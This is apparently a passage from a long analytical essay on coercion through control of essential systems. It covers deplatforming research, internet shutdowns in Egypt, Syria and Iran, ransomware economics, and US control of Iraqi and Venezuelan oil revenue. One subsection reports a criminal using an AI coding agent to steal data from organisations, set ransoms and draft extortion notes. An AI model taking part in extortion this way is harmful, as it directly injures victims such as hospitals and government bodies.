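Research that followed people across sites is less encouraging for the platforms. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, used two large panels that recorded Americans' activity on computers and phones. Among 996 active Parler users, losing Parler raised the probability of visiting another fringe network on a given day by 10.9 percentage points on computers and 15.9 points on phones, and their total fringe activity did not fall. Because the researchers recorded visits, they could not tell whether these people had become more or less committed to any cause or belief.

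An earlier study by Horta Ribeiro and other colleagues tracked two communities that moved to their own sites after Reddit restricted or banned them. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but members of one, r/The_Donald, showed more signs of radicalisation. Banned users can also become more attached to the platform they move to. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) compared users of the right-wing network Gettr whom Twitter had banned with those who still had Twitter accounts. The two groups posted similar content, but the banned users were about five times as active on Gettr and more likely to stay.

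Bans can still limit reach. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024), which Horta Ribeiro also worked on, examined 165 bans of 101 influencers. A year after a ban, Google searches for the influencers were an estimated 63% lower than they would otherwise have been, and visits to their Wikipedia pages were 43% lower.

Several technology companies tried to force the harassment forum Kiwi Farms offline in 2022. According to a study that HackerNoon republished, the forum had outages for several weeks, then recovered once the campaigners lost interest. Its activity fell by about half. Roughly 87% of casual users left, but half the core members stayed, and the newcomers the dispute attracted were increasingly toxic in their first weeks.

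Casual followers seem to drop out when a group becomes harder to find, while committed members move with it. That might satisfy an actor that only wants to shrink a movement's audience. An actor that wants collaboration would need some of those people to switch sides, and the studies contain no sign that any did. But Twitter and Facebook didn't ask for collaboration. For example, they didn't offer to restore banned users' accounts in exchange for information about other members, so the studies can't show how many would have accepted.

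### Egypt, January 2011

In the early hours of 28 January 2011, three days after mass protests began in Cairo, Hosni Mubarak's government cut off nearly all of Egypt's internet and mobile phone service. Protests spread across the city that day. By six in the evening protesters had overwhelmed the police, and the government called in the army, which stayed largely neutral. Mobile calls resumed the next day and the internet on 2 February. Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

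The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued in a conference paper, *Media Disruption Exacerbates Revolutionary Unrest*, that the shutdown had made things worse for the government. In an explanation quoted by Gizmodo in 2011, he said the cut alerted people who had taken no interest in politics until their phones stopped working. It also made people go out and talk face to face to find out what was happening, and it broke one large gathering in Tahrir Square into many smaller ones that were harder to police.

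His theory rests on a threshold model, which Slee (2011) summarised while the paper was still a draft. Each person in a network joins a protest once enough of their contacts have joined, and a few people will protest whatever anyone else does. Suppose someone will march if a third of their contacts are marching. Online, they have ten contacts and one is marching, so they stay at home. If the network goes down, they can see only the three contacts who are neighbours. They go out if the marcher is one of those three, but otherwise they see nobody marching and have even less reason to go. The model therefore shows that a shutdown can spread protest, but not that it usually will.

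Egypt is a single case, and the protests might have spread on 28 January even with the phones working. They had been growing since the 25th, and before the shutdown activists had already called for a "Friday of Anger" after midday prayers that day. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that cutting communications reliably keeps people at home, but much weaker on whether the shutdown itself brought them out. The army's neutrality probably mattered more to the outcome, because although Mubarak could still switch off a network, he could no longer count on anyone to clear the streets.

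### Syria: surveillance in place of informers

Syria's government used force on a vast scale during the civil war. Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, studied how its killings in different parts of the country related to its control of the internet. She used machine learning to help sort more than 60,000 records of killings by the government into targeted and untargeted. A killing counts as targeted if the killers chose the victim as an individual, which excludes deaths from a bomb dropped on a neighbourhood.

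In preliminary results from Gohdes (2014), about one in four killings was targeted in governorates with full internet access, compared with fewer than one in ten where there was no access. She argues that a government can read its opponents' messages while the network is on and find out whom to arrest or kill. Shutting it down, in her account, makes it harder for opponents to organise, but the government loses that information and its violence becomes less discriminating.

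In Kalyvas's account, armies depend on civilians to tell them who the rebels are. Gohdes found the link between access and targeted killing particularly in areas that the government did not fully control, where Kalyvas would expect few people to inform. Surveillance apparently provided some of the information that informers would have. The people whose messages the government read were not collaborating, because they had not knowingly helped it. Reading their messages reduced the government's need for collaborators, but it still needed men to act on what it learned.

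The figures are correlations. The government did not choose at random which districts to cut off, and it may have chosen those it already planned to shell. Fighting also destroys cables, and activists without a connection may find it harder to record how someone died. The cause of an outage can also be uncertain. Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor, said that American hackers had accidentally caused a national outage in late 2012. Gohdes told EFF, a digital rights group, that this outage did not seem to account for the results of her separate work on national outages.

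### Iran's shutdowns of 2025 and 2026

Iran has gone further than Egypt or Syria in separating the people it cuts off from those it keeps connected. Most of its international traffic passes through a gateway run by one state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company, so the state can block that traffic at a single point. A separate domestic network can keep banks, government offices and approved Iranian apps running while the gateway is closed, which makes a long shutdown much easier for the state to bear.

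Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026), in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*, trace how Iran's shutdown methods developed. In November 2019, during protests over fuel prices, Iran withdrew many of its networks from the routing system that networks elsewhere use to reach them. In 2022 it imposed nightly curfews on mobile internet. During the twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025, it left the routes in place and filtered traffic at the gateway, which reduced international traffic by about 90%. People immediately began looking for VPNs, the encrypted connections used to get around censorship; Aryapour (2025), in *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout*, cites a rise of about 707% in searches for them.

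Protests began among Tehran shopkeepers on 28 December 2025 and spread. On the evening of 8 January 2026, international internet traffic fell almost to nothing in just over two hours. At first the government also cut the domestic network, landlines and even the privileged SIM cards of its own people. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) counted about 935,000 Iranian devices visible from abroad before the shutdown and about 19,000 on 24 January. Partial service returned later that month. A second shutdown began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and lasted until 26 May.

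Security forces killed protesters on 8 and 9 January, just as the network went dark, so outsiders can't tell how far people stayed home because they feared being shot and how far because they had difficulty finding one another. But students were protesting at universities again by 20 February, when access was still restricted. The second shutdown had direct costs of $30–40 million a day and indirect losses of perhaps twice that, according to a member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce cited in OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026).

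### Internet access as a reward

Senior officials and some journalists have "white" SIM cards that bypass the filters. During the wartime shutdown, ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) identified nearly 40,000 posts in its sample from accounts that were still online, including those of state-linked media, members of parliament and government supporters. Alimardani's *Iran Wields Wartime Internet Access as a Political Tool* (2026) describes the arrangement as exchanging connectivity for amplification. The arrangement probably produced more propaganda than loyalty. The state gave the cards mostly to people it already trusted, so their posts are poor evidence that access made anyone more loyal.

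A second scheme was open to people with no particular record of loyalty. Filterwatch's *The Digital Frontline* (2026) reported that "Pro Internet" appeared in February and gave an unfiltered connection to people with a business licence, at first only 500 of them. In April the government announced that its top security council had approved the scheme, by then called "Internet Pro", to keep businesses going. Applicants had to match their national ID to their SIM card and accept monitored access, according to Filterwatch's *From the Open Internet to Internet Sovereignty* (2026). A related pilot at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce also required a signed pledge not to "misuse" the connection.

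Approval saved users a lot of money. The official scheme charged 400,000 rials per gigabyte for blocked sites. *The price of access* (Payande, 2026), which draws on interviews with ten business owners, technicians and users, found that unofficial connections cost 4 to 7 million rials per gigabyte during the war, at least ten times as much. In return the state got identifiable, traceable customers who had a reason to behave, which is a modest form of obedience. It is doubtful that the state also gained goodwill, because rewarding a few people can easily make everyone else feel punished. *Digital bomb* (Stephen N R) reported public anger at the privileged SIM cards, some of which were already on the black market, and criticism from labour unions, lawyers' groups and the Iranian Psychiatric Association.

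Iran's clearest attempt to extract support, which began before the national shutdowns, targeted individual phone lines. From the summer of 2024 the authorities cut off the SIM cards of people who had criticised the state online. Radio Farda's *Speak Out, Lose Service* describes a text message telling users that "artificial intelligence" had identified their hostile activities and listing what they had to do to get their service back. Some had to delete posts and sign a pledge. The authorities told Ali Akbar Gorji, a professor of constitutional law, to post up to 20 times in support of the Islamic Republic. Losing a phone number can also cut people off from every service that uses it to confirm their identity. Another man said he had lost access to online banking and ride-hailing apps.

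The state demanded more than silence, since people had to speak for it in public. The journalist Sadaf Fatemi deleted critical posts after losing her phone line, so the pressure worked on at least some people. But a professor who praises the government to get his line back hasn't necessarily changed his mind, and readers who know about the practice will discount what he writes. His posts could still help the state if other critics stopped trusting him.

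One man also told IranWire that after his phone went dead, police officers demanded that he publish pro-government posts and threatened to arrest him if he refused. Without that threat, he might have bought a SIM card in someone else's name. Very large numbers of Iranians did get around the general restrictions. Payande cites an estimate that 82% of users rely on VPNs, and in September 2026 the first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, complained that the mass use of such tools weakened the state's control over online security, according to Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета*.

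Iran's enemies also tried to win Iranians' cooperation through their phones. In the first hours of the attack on 28 February, hackers took over Bade Saba, a prayer-times app with more than 30 million installs, and sent its users notifications headed "Help has arrived!" According to Filterwatch, the messages urged members of the security forces to surrender and join the people, and promised forgiveness to those who did. The hackers were asking for active defection, which Twitter never asked of the users it banned. They had aircraft overhead but no troops in Iranian cities to protect a soldier who accepted. Within days the Revolutionary Guards' intelligence arm was texting warnings that it would treat any disturbance as direct cooperation with the enemy. There are no reports of soldiers changing sides because of the app.

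## Ransomware: extortion by attackers who are never present

Ransomware gangs have no authority over anybody, unlike the United States, which enforced sanctions through companies bound by its law, or Iran, which shut down networks the state ran. They break into an organisation's computers, usually from another country, make its files unusable or copy them, and demand money to restore the files or keep the copies private. They generally have nobody nearby to hurt victims who refuse or protect those who pay. Ransomware is therefore the clearest existing case of a distant actor seizing a system people need and demanding something in return.

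### What a victim pays for

In the older kind of attack, the gang encrypts the victim's files and sells the key to decrypt them. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) models an organisation that pays if and only if r ≤ L/b, where r is the ransom, L measures the data it stands to lose, and b is its level of effort on backups. Doubling backup effort therefore halves the largest ransom worth paying.

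*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) examined 481 attacks on organisations between 2019 and 2022, using Dutch records from the police and from a firm that helps victims recover. Victims whose backups fully worked were much less likely to negotiate or pay. In an earlier study by the same lead researcher, they were up to 27 times less likely to pay, according to the University of Twente's *UT maps decision making processes of victims of ransomware*. Insurance raised the sums that victims paid by up to 2.8 times, but did not make them pay more often.

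Gangs know this, so they attack the backups too. Some quietly change the backup settings and wait for the clean copies to expire before encrypting anything. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* attributes two-thirds of decisions to pay to unavailable backups. Veeam sells backup software, so it has an interest in this finding, but the Dutch results are consistent with it.

### Why anyone believes a criminal's promise

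The formula assumes that payment brings the files back. A real victim pays first, cannot sue, and often has little idea who the attackers are. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) uses game theory to show that victims will pay only if they think it gives them a good chance of recovery, so a gang needs a reputation for keeping its word. Many gangs have worked to build one. *Ransomware* (2022) cites figures showing that 98% of companies that paid in the second half of 2019 received a working decryption tool. The developers of one strain, SamSam, even gave their victims technical support.

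Of the 119 Dutch victims who paid, three never got a key, eight got one that was late or faulty, and at least nine faced a further demand. One manufacturer paid about €22,000 in 2020 and received only one of its three keys. It got the other two by pointing out how much withholding them would damage the attackers' reputation. Another organisation paid €10,000 in 2021, but the attackers then claimed that this was the price per server and asked for about €1.3 million. The organisation refused and spent at least €2.5 million on recovery.

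Many gangs now steal data, with or without encrypting it, and charge for a promise to delete it. This promise is much harder to believe than a promise to supply a decryption key, because a victim can test a key at once but can never check that no copy of the data remains. In February 2024 police took over the servers of LockBit, one of the most active gangs, and found data from victims who had paid. According to Veeam, LockBit had not intentionally deleted any since 2022. In 2026 someone leaked the chat logs of the Silent Ransom Group, which extorts law firms. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) notes that the logs included the names of several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret.

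Victims seem to have learned from such cases. The gang CL0P steals data from many organisations at once through flaws in software they all use. Veeam reports that nearly 20% of victims paid after one such campaign in 2023, around 2.5% after a second months later, and none after a third in 2024.

### How many victims pay

No one counts every ransomware attack, and official figures cover payments better than refusals to pay. *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), which FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, compiled from reports by banks and other financial firms, puts payments at about $1.1 billion in 2023, the highest total on record, and $734 million in 2024, including some attempted payments. Chainalysis, which sells cryptocurrency tracing to governments and companies, put the 2024 total at $892 million. Its first count for 2025 was about $820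 million, which it expected to rise to $900 million, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*.

The longest series on the share of victims who pay comes from Coveware, a Veeam subsidiary that negotiates with attackers on victims' behalf.

| Period | Share of Coveware's cases that ended in payment |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 77% |
| 2020 | 70% |
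| 2021 | 49% |
| 2022 | 41% |
| 2023 | 37% |
| 2024 | 30% |
| 2025 | 24% |
| January–March 2026 | 23% |
| April–June 2026 | 19% |
| July–September 2026 | just over 20% |

Coveware's clients are not a representative sample, and other estimates of how many victims pay differ a lot. Only 24.7% of the Dutch victims paid between 2019 and 2022, when Coveware's annual rate never fell below 40%. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a security company's survey, found that 48% of victims with encrypted data had paid, close to its average for the past four years. Those victims have the most reason to pay, so part of the decline in Coveware's rate may come from the spread of attacks that only steal data.

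Even so, the decline is probably real, because others who count differently have also found one. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that Chainalysis's payment rate fell from 78.9% in 2022 to about 28% in 2025. Hinton (2026) reports in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* that the share of the security firm GuidePoint's clients who paid fell from 50% to just under 21% within a year, though the latest figure is based on only 29 negotiations.

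Better backups and more practice at recovery explain much of the change. Companies also learned that they had to notify regulators and customers even if they paid, so a gang's silence was worth much less to them. Police broke up several large gangs, and some of the smaller ones that replaced them use such poor software that experts can unlock the files without a ransom. Attackers have more leverage when they stop the victim's work. In early 2026, a disproportionate share of payments still went to gangs that encrypt files, according to Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026).

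The gangs have made up for refusals to pay by attacking more organisations. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, reports a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026. The average price of access to a hacked company fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to figures in The Record. A gang can therefore keep operating when four out of five victims refuse. An actor that needed the cooperation of one particular port or power station could not simply turn to another if it refused.

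### Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare

On 7 May 2021 the gang DarkSide encrypted business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The attack did not reach the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the line down as a precaution. Within about a day it had paid 75 bitcoin, then worth $4.4 million. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, said he agreed to pay because he did not know how bad the damage was or how long repairs would take. The decryption tool was so slow that the company relied largely on its own backups. The pipeline restarted on 12 May and took several more days to return to normal, while drivers across the Southeast queued for petrol and thousands of stations ran dry.

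Colonial had also called the FBI. On 7 June the Justice Department announced that it had recovered 63.7 of the bitcoin, by then worth about $2.3 million. DarkSide had already announced, a week after the attack, that it was closing because it had lost control of its servers. The gang had accidentally seized something so important that a government came after it. Any extortionist who attacks infrastructure faces this problem. Distant attackers are hard to arrest, but they still need servers and a place to keep their money, and a government may be able to seize both.

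Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth Group, handles insurance claims and prescriptions for much of the American health system. Attackers stole patient data and then, on 21 February 2024, encrypted the company's systems with software from the gang ALPHV. Pharmacies could not check patients' insurance, and hospitals and doctors went unpaid for weeks. UnitedHealth paid $22 million in bitcoin in early March.

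ALPHV's operators disappeared with the whole ransom, cheating their affiliate, the hacker who had carried out the attack in return for a share. The affiliate still had the data, and in April a second gang, RansomHub, published samples of it and demanded another payment. The breach affected about 193 million people, and the attack cost UnitedHealth roughly $3.1 billion in 2024, about 140 times the ransom.

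ALPHV had reason to protect its reputation until it decided to leave the business, when the $22 million was worth more to it than being trusted in future. Reputation restrains remote extortionists only while they expect to deal with others who will hear how they behaved. An actor that planned to run a power grid for decades would have a stronger reason to keep its promises, provided people believed it would last.

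### What victims gave besides money

Most victims who gave in only paid money, but some also kept the attack secret. Uber paid hackers $100,000 in 2016 and hid the theft of data on 57 million people for a year. A jury later convicted its former security chief, Joseph Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation. Hiding the theft from the authorities resembles the passive help that the rebels Kalyvas describes wanted from villagers, but Uber was protecting itself at least as much as the hackers.

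Other victims have more ordinary reasons for not reporting attacks. Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that Dutch companies report around 40% of attacks to the police. In *Negotiating, Paying, and Reporting After Ransomware Victimisation*, fewer than one in three victims had contacted the police. Those who hadn't had often solved the problem without the police or thought the police couldn't help. For *Victim decision-making during ransomware attacks*, Voce and Morgan (2026) interviewed 33 Australian victims, only one of whom admitted paying. Some ransom messages had warned them not to contact the authorities, but most still sought help, usually from friends, relatives or colleagues who knew about computers.

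Attackers have occasionally asked for active help. A strain called Popcorn Time, which researchers found in 2016 while it was still in development, offered victims a free key if they infected two other people who then paid. There is no well-documented case of anyone accepting. In 2025 a member of the Medusa gang offered the BBC's cyber correspondent 15% of a ransom, later 25%, for access through his work computer, according to Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026). He reported the approach.

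Gangs recruit willing helpers from among people they have never attacked. Affiliates like the one in the Change Healthcare case choose victims, break in and negotiate for operators they may never meet, in return for most of the ransom. In December 2025 two Americans who had worked for companies that help ransomware victims pleaded guilty to a conspiracy in which they had attacked companies as ALPHV affiliates. Money alone can evidently buy active collaboration at a distance, at least from people who expect not to be caught, while seizing a system people need has produced very little of it.

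Ransomware also gives the two sides little reason to cooperate for long. Once a gang has handed over a working key, its only remaining leverage is the threat to publish stolen data, and that threat makes its promises hard to believe. Armed groups that collect protection money under threat of death can come back every month. A controller of electricity could also collect repeatedly, but without violence, by supplying power each day to those who cooperated and cutting it off when they stopped. Customers could check every day whether it had kept its promise.

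### Bans on paying

Each ransom payment finances attacks on other people, so some governments want to ban payment. North Carolina barred its public agencies from paying in 2021, and Florida followed in 2022. American sanctions law already forbids payments to listed gangs. In July 2025 the British government said it would ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying, and require other companies to notify it before they pay. The argument for a ban is that gangs will have no reason to attack a hospital if they know it cannot pay.

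A ban on ransom payments can deter gangs only if they believe that a hospital would obey it, even with patients at risk. In Sophos' survey, 72% of state and local government organisations paid, the highest share of any sector. The Dutch researcher Tom Meurs told Computer Weekly that a ban would probably do more harm than good, and there is little good evidence on whether the American bans have reduced attacks. A ban makes the state a mild rival enforcer, since it punishes victims for paying the attacker. But a fine may not deter a company that expects to go bankrupt without its files.

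### Extortion run by AI

In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. A person directed the campaign, but the agent helped decide what to take, studied the victims' finances to set the ransoms, and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The same month, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University.

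By 2026 AI was also making the earlier stages of an attack easier. Chainalysis warned that AI was helping to industrialise the trade in access to hacked companies, and Veeam described criminals cloning an executive's voice to get a fraudulent transfer approved.

AI could also let gangs negotiate with every victim at once. Meurs and colleagues argue that negotiating takes so much time that it is worthwhile only with richer victims, so gangs give poorer ones a fixed price. Among 237 negotiations that became public, none with ten messages or fewer ended in payment, compared with about 45% of those with more than 100. Victims who already meant to pay probably talked for longer, so the extra messages may explain only part of this difference. An AI agent would also have as much trouble as a human criminal in proving that it had deleted the data.

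## American control of Iraqi and Venezuelan oil revenue

If controlling a government's income can replace stationing troops in its country, there should be signs of it in Iraq and Venezuela. The United States has had a hold on Iraq's income for 23 years, because buyers of Iraqi oil pay into an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and oil provides about 90% of the Iraqi state's budget. American troops were also in Iraq for most of that time, so it is hard to tell whether its politicians were responding to the soldiers or to the money. The last troops left on 30 September 2026, according to AP's *Twenty-three years after the Iraq War began, US troops are gone* (2026), but the account is still there. In Venezuela, the United States took control of the oil revenue in January 2026, after a raid but without an occupation.

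### Iraq's account in New York

After the 2003 invasion, the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iraq and directed the country's oil revenue into a new Development Fund for Iraq. The American-led occupation authority opened the fund at the New York Fed, partly to protect the money from creditors and lawsuits over Saddam Hussein's rule. Reuters' *How the U.S. controls Iraq’s oil revenues* (2026) reports that President George W. Bush signed an order to set up the arrangement, that every president since has renewed it, and that the fund eventually became an account of Iraq's central bank.

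The money belongs to Iraq, and Iraqi officials told Reuters that keeping it in New York protects it from claimants, gives foreign banks confidence and helps the government resist Iran-allied groups that want easier access to dollars. The account is therefore useful to Iraq, like the services through which Mann thought states acquired infrastructural power.

Iraq's state oil marketing company gives buyers 30 to 60 days to pay after a tanker loads, as Rudaw, a Kurdish news organisation, explained in March 2026. The payment must then clear the Fed's compliance checks before it reaches an account that Iraq's central bank and finance ministry manage jointly. The ministry pays salaries in dinars, so it sells the dollars to the central bank, which adds them to its reserves. Importers buy dollars from those reserves through Iraqi banks to pay foreign suppliers. The central bank also flies in some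 dollars as banknotes, largely for travellers.

In a July 2026 Atlantic Council article, Ahmed Tabaqchali, a strategist at a fund that invests in Iraq, reported that oil brought in $10.9 billion from March to May, while war with Iran was disrupting exports. The ministry sold $8.1 billion of this for dinars, which covered over a third of its spending. From March to June the central bank sold $18.3 billion for imports and other foreign payments.

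If the banknote shipments stopped, travellers would have to rely more on bank cards. If Washington blocked the revenue account, the government would lose its main source of money for salaries and pensions, and the central bank would stop receiving the dollars it needs to support the dinar. Iraq could live off its reserves for a time. Rudaw put them at $97.6 billion in February, enough for about 21 months of dollar sales at that spring's rate. Washington could freeze some of the reserves too, but it is unclear how much. Rudaw counted only about $2 billion in Iraq's accounts at the New York Fed, whereas The Jerusalem Post's *Iraq says US agrees to continue dollar cash shipments* puts Iraq's reserves in the United States at more than $100 billion.

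### The warning of January 2020

On 3 January 2020 an American drone strike in Baghdad killed the Iraqi militia leader Abu Mahdi al-Muhandis and Qasem Soleimani, commander of the Quds Force, the foreign arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Two days later the Iraqi parliament voted to expel foreign forces, including some 5,200 Americans. Trump publicly threatened sanctions. Iraqi officials quoted in AFP's *Iraq warns of 'collapse' if Trump blocks oil cash* said a caller had told the prime minister's office that the United States would block the account in New York if Iraq expelled American troops. Another official said Washington was considering a milder step, cutting cash deliveries to about a third of their usual size.

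The troops stayed, and Reuters reported that Baghdad backed down. But Iraq might well have kept the troops without any threat. The vote did not bind the government, and most Kurdish and Sunni members had boycotted it. The prime minister, Adil Abdul-Mahdi, supported the vote, but he had already resigned and was only a caretaker. The threat also caused anger, and one official told AFP that carrying it out would "lose Iraq" to Russia, China and Iran. In 2020 Washington was using the account to keep its soldiers in Iraq, not to replace them.

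### Stricter checks on transfers, 2022 to 2025

Washington's longest-running demand has been that Iraq stop dollars from reaching Iran. For years Iraq's central bank sold dollars for dinars to private banks and exchange houses at a daily auction. A former White House official told OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, that fraud in the auction had been "well known for years". In November 2022 the central bank began requiring much more information about who would receive each transfer abroad. The New York Fed and the US Treasury had spent two years planning the change with Iraqi officials.

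Traders who couldn't or wouldn't supply the information bought dollars on the street, where the price rose well above the official rate. Hundreds of Iraqis protested outside the central bank in January 2023, and the government replaced the bank's governor but kept the new rules. Later that year the Treasury and the New York Fed barred 14 Iraqi banks from making dollar transfers. The street price jumped again, and Tabaqchali (2023) described this as almost a replay of the earlier episode. Iraq ended the auction at the start of 2025.

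Iraq's controls on dollar transactions are the most thorough compliance Washington has obtained through the account. By early 2026, 95% of Iraq's international transfers went through banks with established foreign partners, up from 40% in 2023. A risk-management firm nominated by the New York Fed reviews these banks' transactions. Iraqis who buy dollars for a trip have to give their passport number and destination. Iraqi central bankers knowingly helped to build this system, which counts as active collaboration, but many of them also wanted a modern banking system regardless of any threat. The Fed could enforce its side remotely by refusing individual transfers.

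The checks did not cover oil smuggling, which gave Iran a substitute source of money. According to Reuters' sources, one smuggling network earned at least $1 billion a year for Iran and its Iraqi allies. A key member was Asaib Ahl al-Haq, an armed group that also runs candidates for parliament.

### Choosing a prime minister in 2026

Iraq held elections in November 2025, and parties linked to Iran-backed militias gained seats. Over the next two months, the senior American diplomat in Baghdad, Joshua Harris, repeatedly warned Iraqi leaders about 58 members of parliament whom Washington considered close to Iran. An Iraqi official said in Reuters' *US threatens to starve Iraq of its oil dollars over Iranian influence* (2026) that the United States would suspend dollar transfers if any of them were in the cabinet. The leader of Asaib Ahl al-Haq, Qais al-Khazali, reportedly offered to withdraw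 one of his own men, Adnan Faihan, as first deputy speaker, but Faihan still held the post when Reuters published its report in January.

That month Trump also threatened to end all American support for Iraq if the former prime minister Nouri al-Maliki returned to office. The Coordination Framework, the alliance of Shia parties with the most seats, had nominated him. The alliance at first refused to drop Maliki, and one of its members, Ali al-Dafa'i, told The New Region that doing so would mean retreating from a national decision. But in late April, Maliki withdrew and the alliance nominated Ali al-Zaidi, a 40-year-old banker who had never held government office. Gulf News' *Iraqi president nominates Ali Al Zaidi as PM-designate* (2026) attributes the change to American pressure.

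The pressure probably mattered a great deal, but other factors also worked against Maliki. He had many enemies at home, having been in office when Islamic State took nearly a third of the country in 2014. Chatham House's *What Nouri al-Maliki’s prime minister bid tells us about Iraq* (2026) points out that Iraq's political leaders also tend to choose weak prime ministers who threaten none of them. The United States had gone to war with Iran at the end of February and was fighting Iran's allies inside Iraq. The war also cut Iraq's oil income to roughly half its normal level, which made a threat to the rest more frightening.

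Days before al-Zaidi's nomination, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration had also stopped some of the money by blocking a plane carrying nearly $500 million in banknotes. FDD (2026), a Washington institute that favours pressure on Iran, saw this as useful short-term leverage over the militias, which had launched hundreds of drone and rocket attacks on American targets in Iraq.

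Tabaqchali estimates that the United States withheld between $1 billion and $1.5 billion in all, and that this did almost no economic damage. Oil revenue still reached the government, and the street price of the dollar barely moved. The price rose by about 11% when the United States stopped cash shipments in 2015, but by 2026 Iraq relied much less on cash. His fund has an interest in making Iraq look stable, but his figures for reserves and transfers come from the central bank.

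The New Arab's *US sends dollar shipment to Iraq but threatens sanctions* (2026) reported two deliveries in June, though other reports date the resumption to early July. By then, according to Mahmoud's *US resumes dollar shipments to Iraq after months-long suspension, official says* (2026), al-Zaidi had appointed a new central bank governor and started to address corruption and disarmament. If the halt influenced him, it probably did so as a warning about the revenue account, because the missing banknotes did Iraq so little harm.

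Iraq has also been reducing its exposure by raising gold from 8.5% to 27% of its central bank's reserves since 2024. Rudaw links this to fear that the New York Fed could restrict Iraq's access to its dollars without notice. Gold lets Iraq resist American pressure for longer, but Iraq cannot easily avoid American banks while it sells its oil for dollars.

### Militias that have not disarmed

The armed groups have given up much less than the politicians. American troops left in September with the militias still armed, and the deadline for disarming them had slipped to June 2027 (Ben Ari, 2026, *US completes Iraq withdrawal after 12-year ISIS mission*). Kataib Hezbollah, one of the strongest of the Iran-backed groups, has kept the Iraqi state out of Jurf al-Sakhar, a district south of Baghdad, since 2014. According to Khalid (2026), in *Washington "Left Iraq but Holds Its Purse Strings"*, al-Zaidi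 set a deadline for the group to leave after a leaked government report accused it of draining state pipelines there, and the group mobilised about 8,000 fighters. Esmail Qaani, Soleimani's successor at the Quds Force, then flew to Baghdad and talked with al-Zaidi until dawn, and Khalid credits him with settling the dispute.

Washington could threaten to bankrupt al-Zaidi's government but not protect him from 8,000 armed men nearby. He seems to understand this. According to Axios (2026), he joined the funeral procession in Najaf for Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, then met Trump, who had ordered Khamenei's killing, at the White House.

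Blocking the account would also be a clumsy way to disarm a militia. Baghdad pays tens of thousands of militiamen through the Popular Mobilisation Forces, an official umbrella body that includes Kataib Hezbollah's brigades. A cut-off would eventually affect them, but it would also affect teachers, pensioners and the army, and could bring down the prime minister whom Washington had just helped into office. An American diplomat called restricting Iraq's cash "the nuclear option" in 2019.

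### Venezuelan oil money after the capture of Maduro

On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and took him to New York for trial. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president, and most of his government stayed in place. The United States took over marketing Venezuela's oil, and the proceeds went into accounts it controlled.

Trump gave this arrangement a legal basis on 9 January in the White House's *Executive Order 14373* (2026). Under the order, the money is Venezuelan property, which the US Treasury holds as a custodian and pays out only as the secretary of state directs. Creditors cannot seize it through American courts. Bush gave Iraq's oil money similar protection, but that money is in an account belonging to Iraq's central bank, while Venezuela's is in Treasury accounts.

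The first $500 million of Venezuelan oil revenue went through an account in Qatar. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress that Venezuela had agreed to submit a budget request to the State Department for approval every month. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Took Over Venezuela's Oil Industry* reports that nearly 100 million barrels, worth an estimated $8 billion, had passed through the system by the end of April. Roxanna Vigil, the former Treasury sanctions adviser who wrote it, criticised the administration in June for publishing almost nothing about where the money went.

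More figures came out in November. A confidential report by the accounting firm KPMG put the total received at $12.26 billion, according to The Rio Times' *US Account Took In US$12.26B Venezuelan Oil* (2026). The State Department said it had returned $12.11 billion, or 98.7% of the funds, according to The Rio Times' *US Returned US$12.1B of Venezuelan Oil Cash* (2026). Most of the money supplied Venezuela's banks with dollars, according to EFE's *El Gobierno de Trump gestionó 12.000 millones de dólares del petróleo* (2026). Since Washington keeps hardly any of the money, its leverage comes from deciding when to release it and for what purpose.

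Rodríguez has given up control over oil sales and much of the state's spending, and her government has opened the oil industry further to private companies. In return she has received diplomatic recognition and temporary relief from sanctions, which Washington can revoke at any time. Her government has conceded less politically. In June it still held more than 400 political prisoners, the same group was in power, and there was no agreed plan for elections. She can meet most of the demands Washington has made so far without leaving office.

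### How much the raid and the navy contributed

The United States had sanctioned Venezuela's state oil company since 2019 without dislodging Maduro. In December 2025 Trump ordered a naval blockade of sanctioned tankers going to or from Venezuela, and American forces began to seize ships. After the raid he warned that Rodríguez might fare worse than Maduro if she did not cooperate. Venezuela made far greater concessions within weeks of the raid than it had during seven years of economic pressure, so force mostly explains the initial change.

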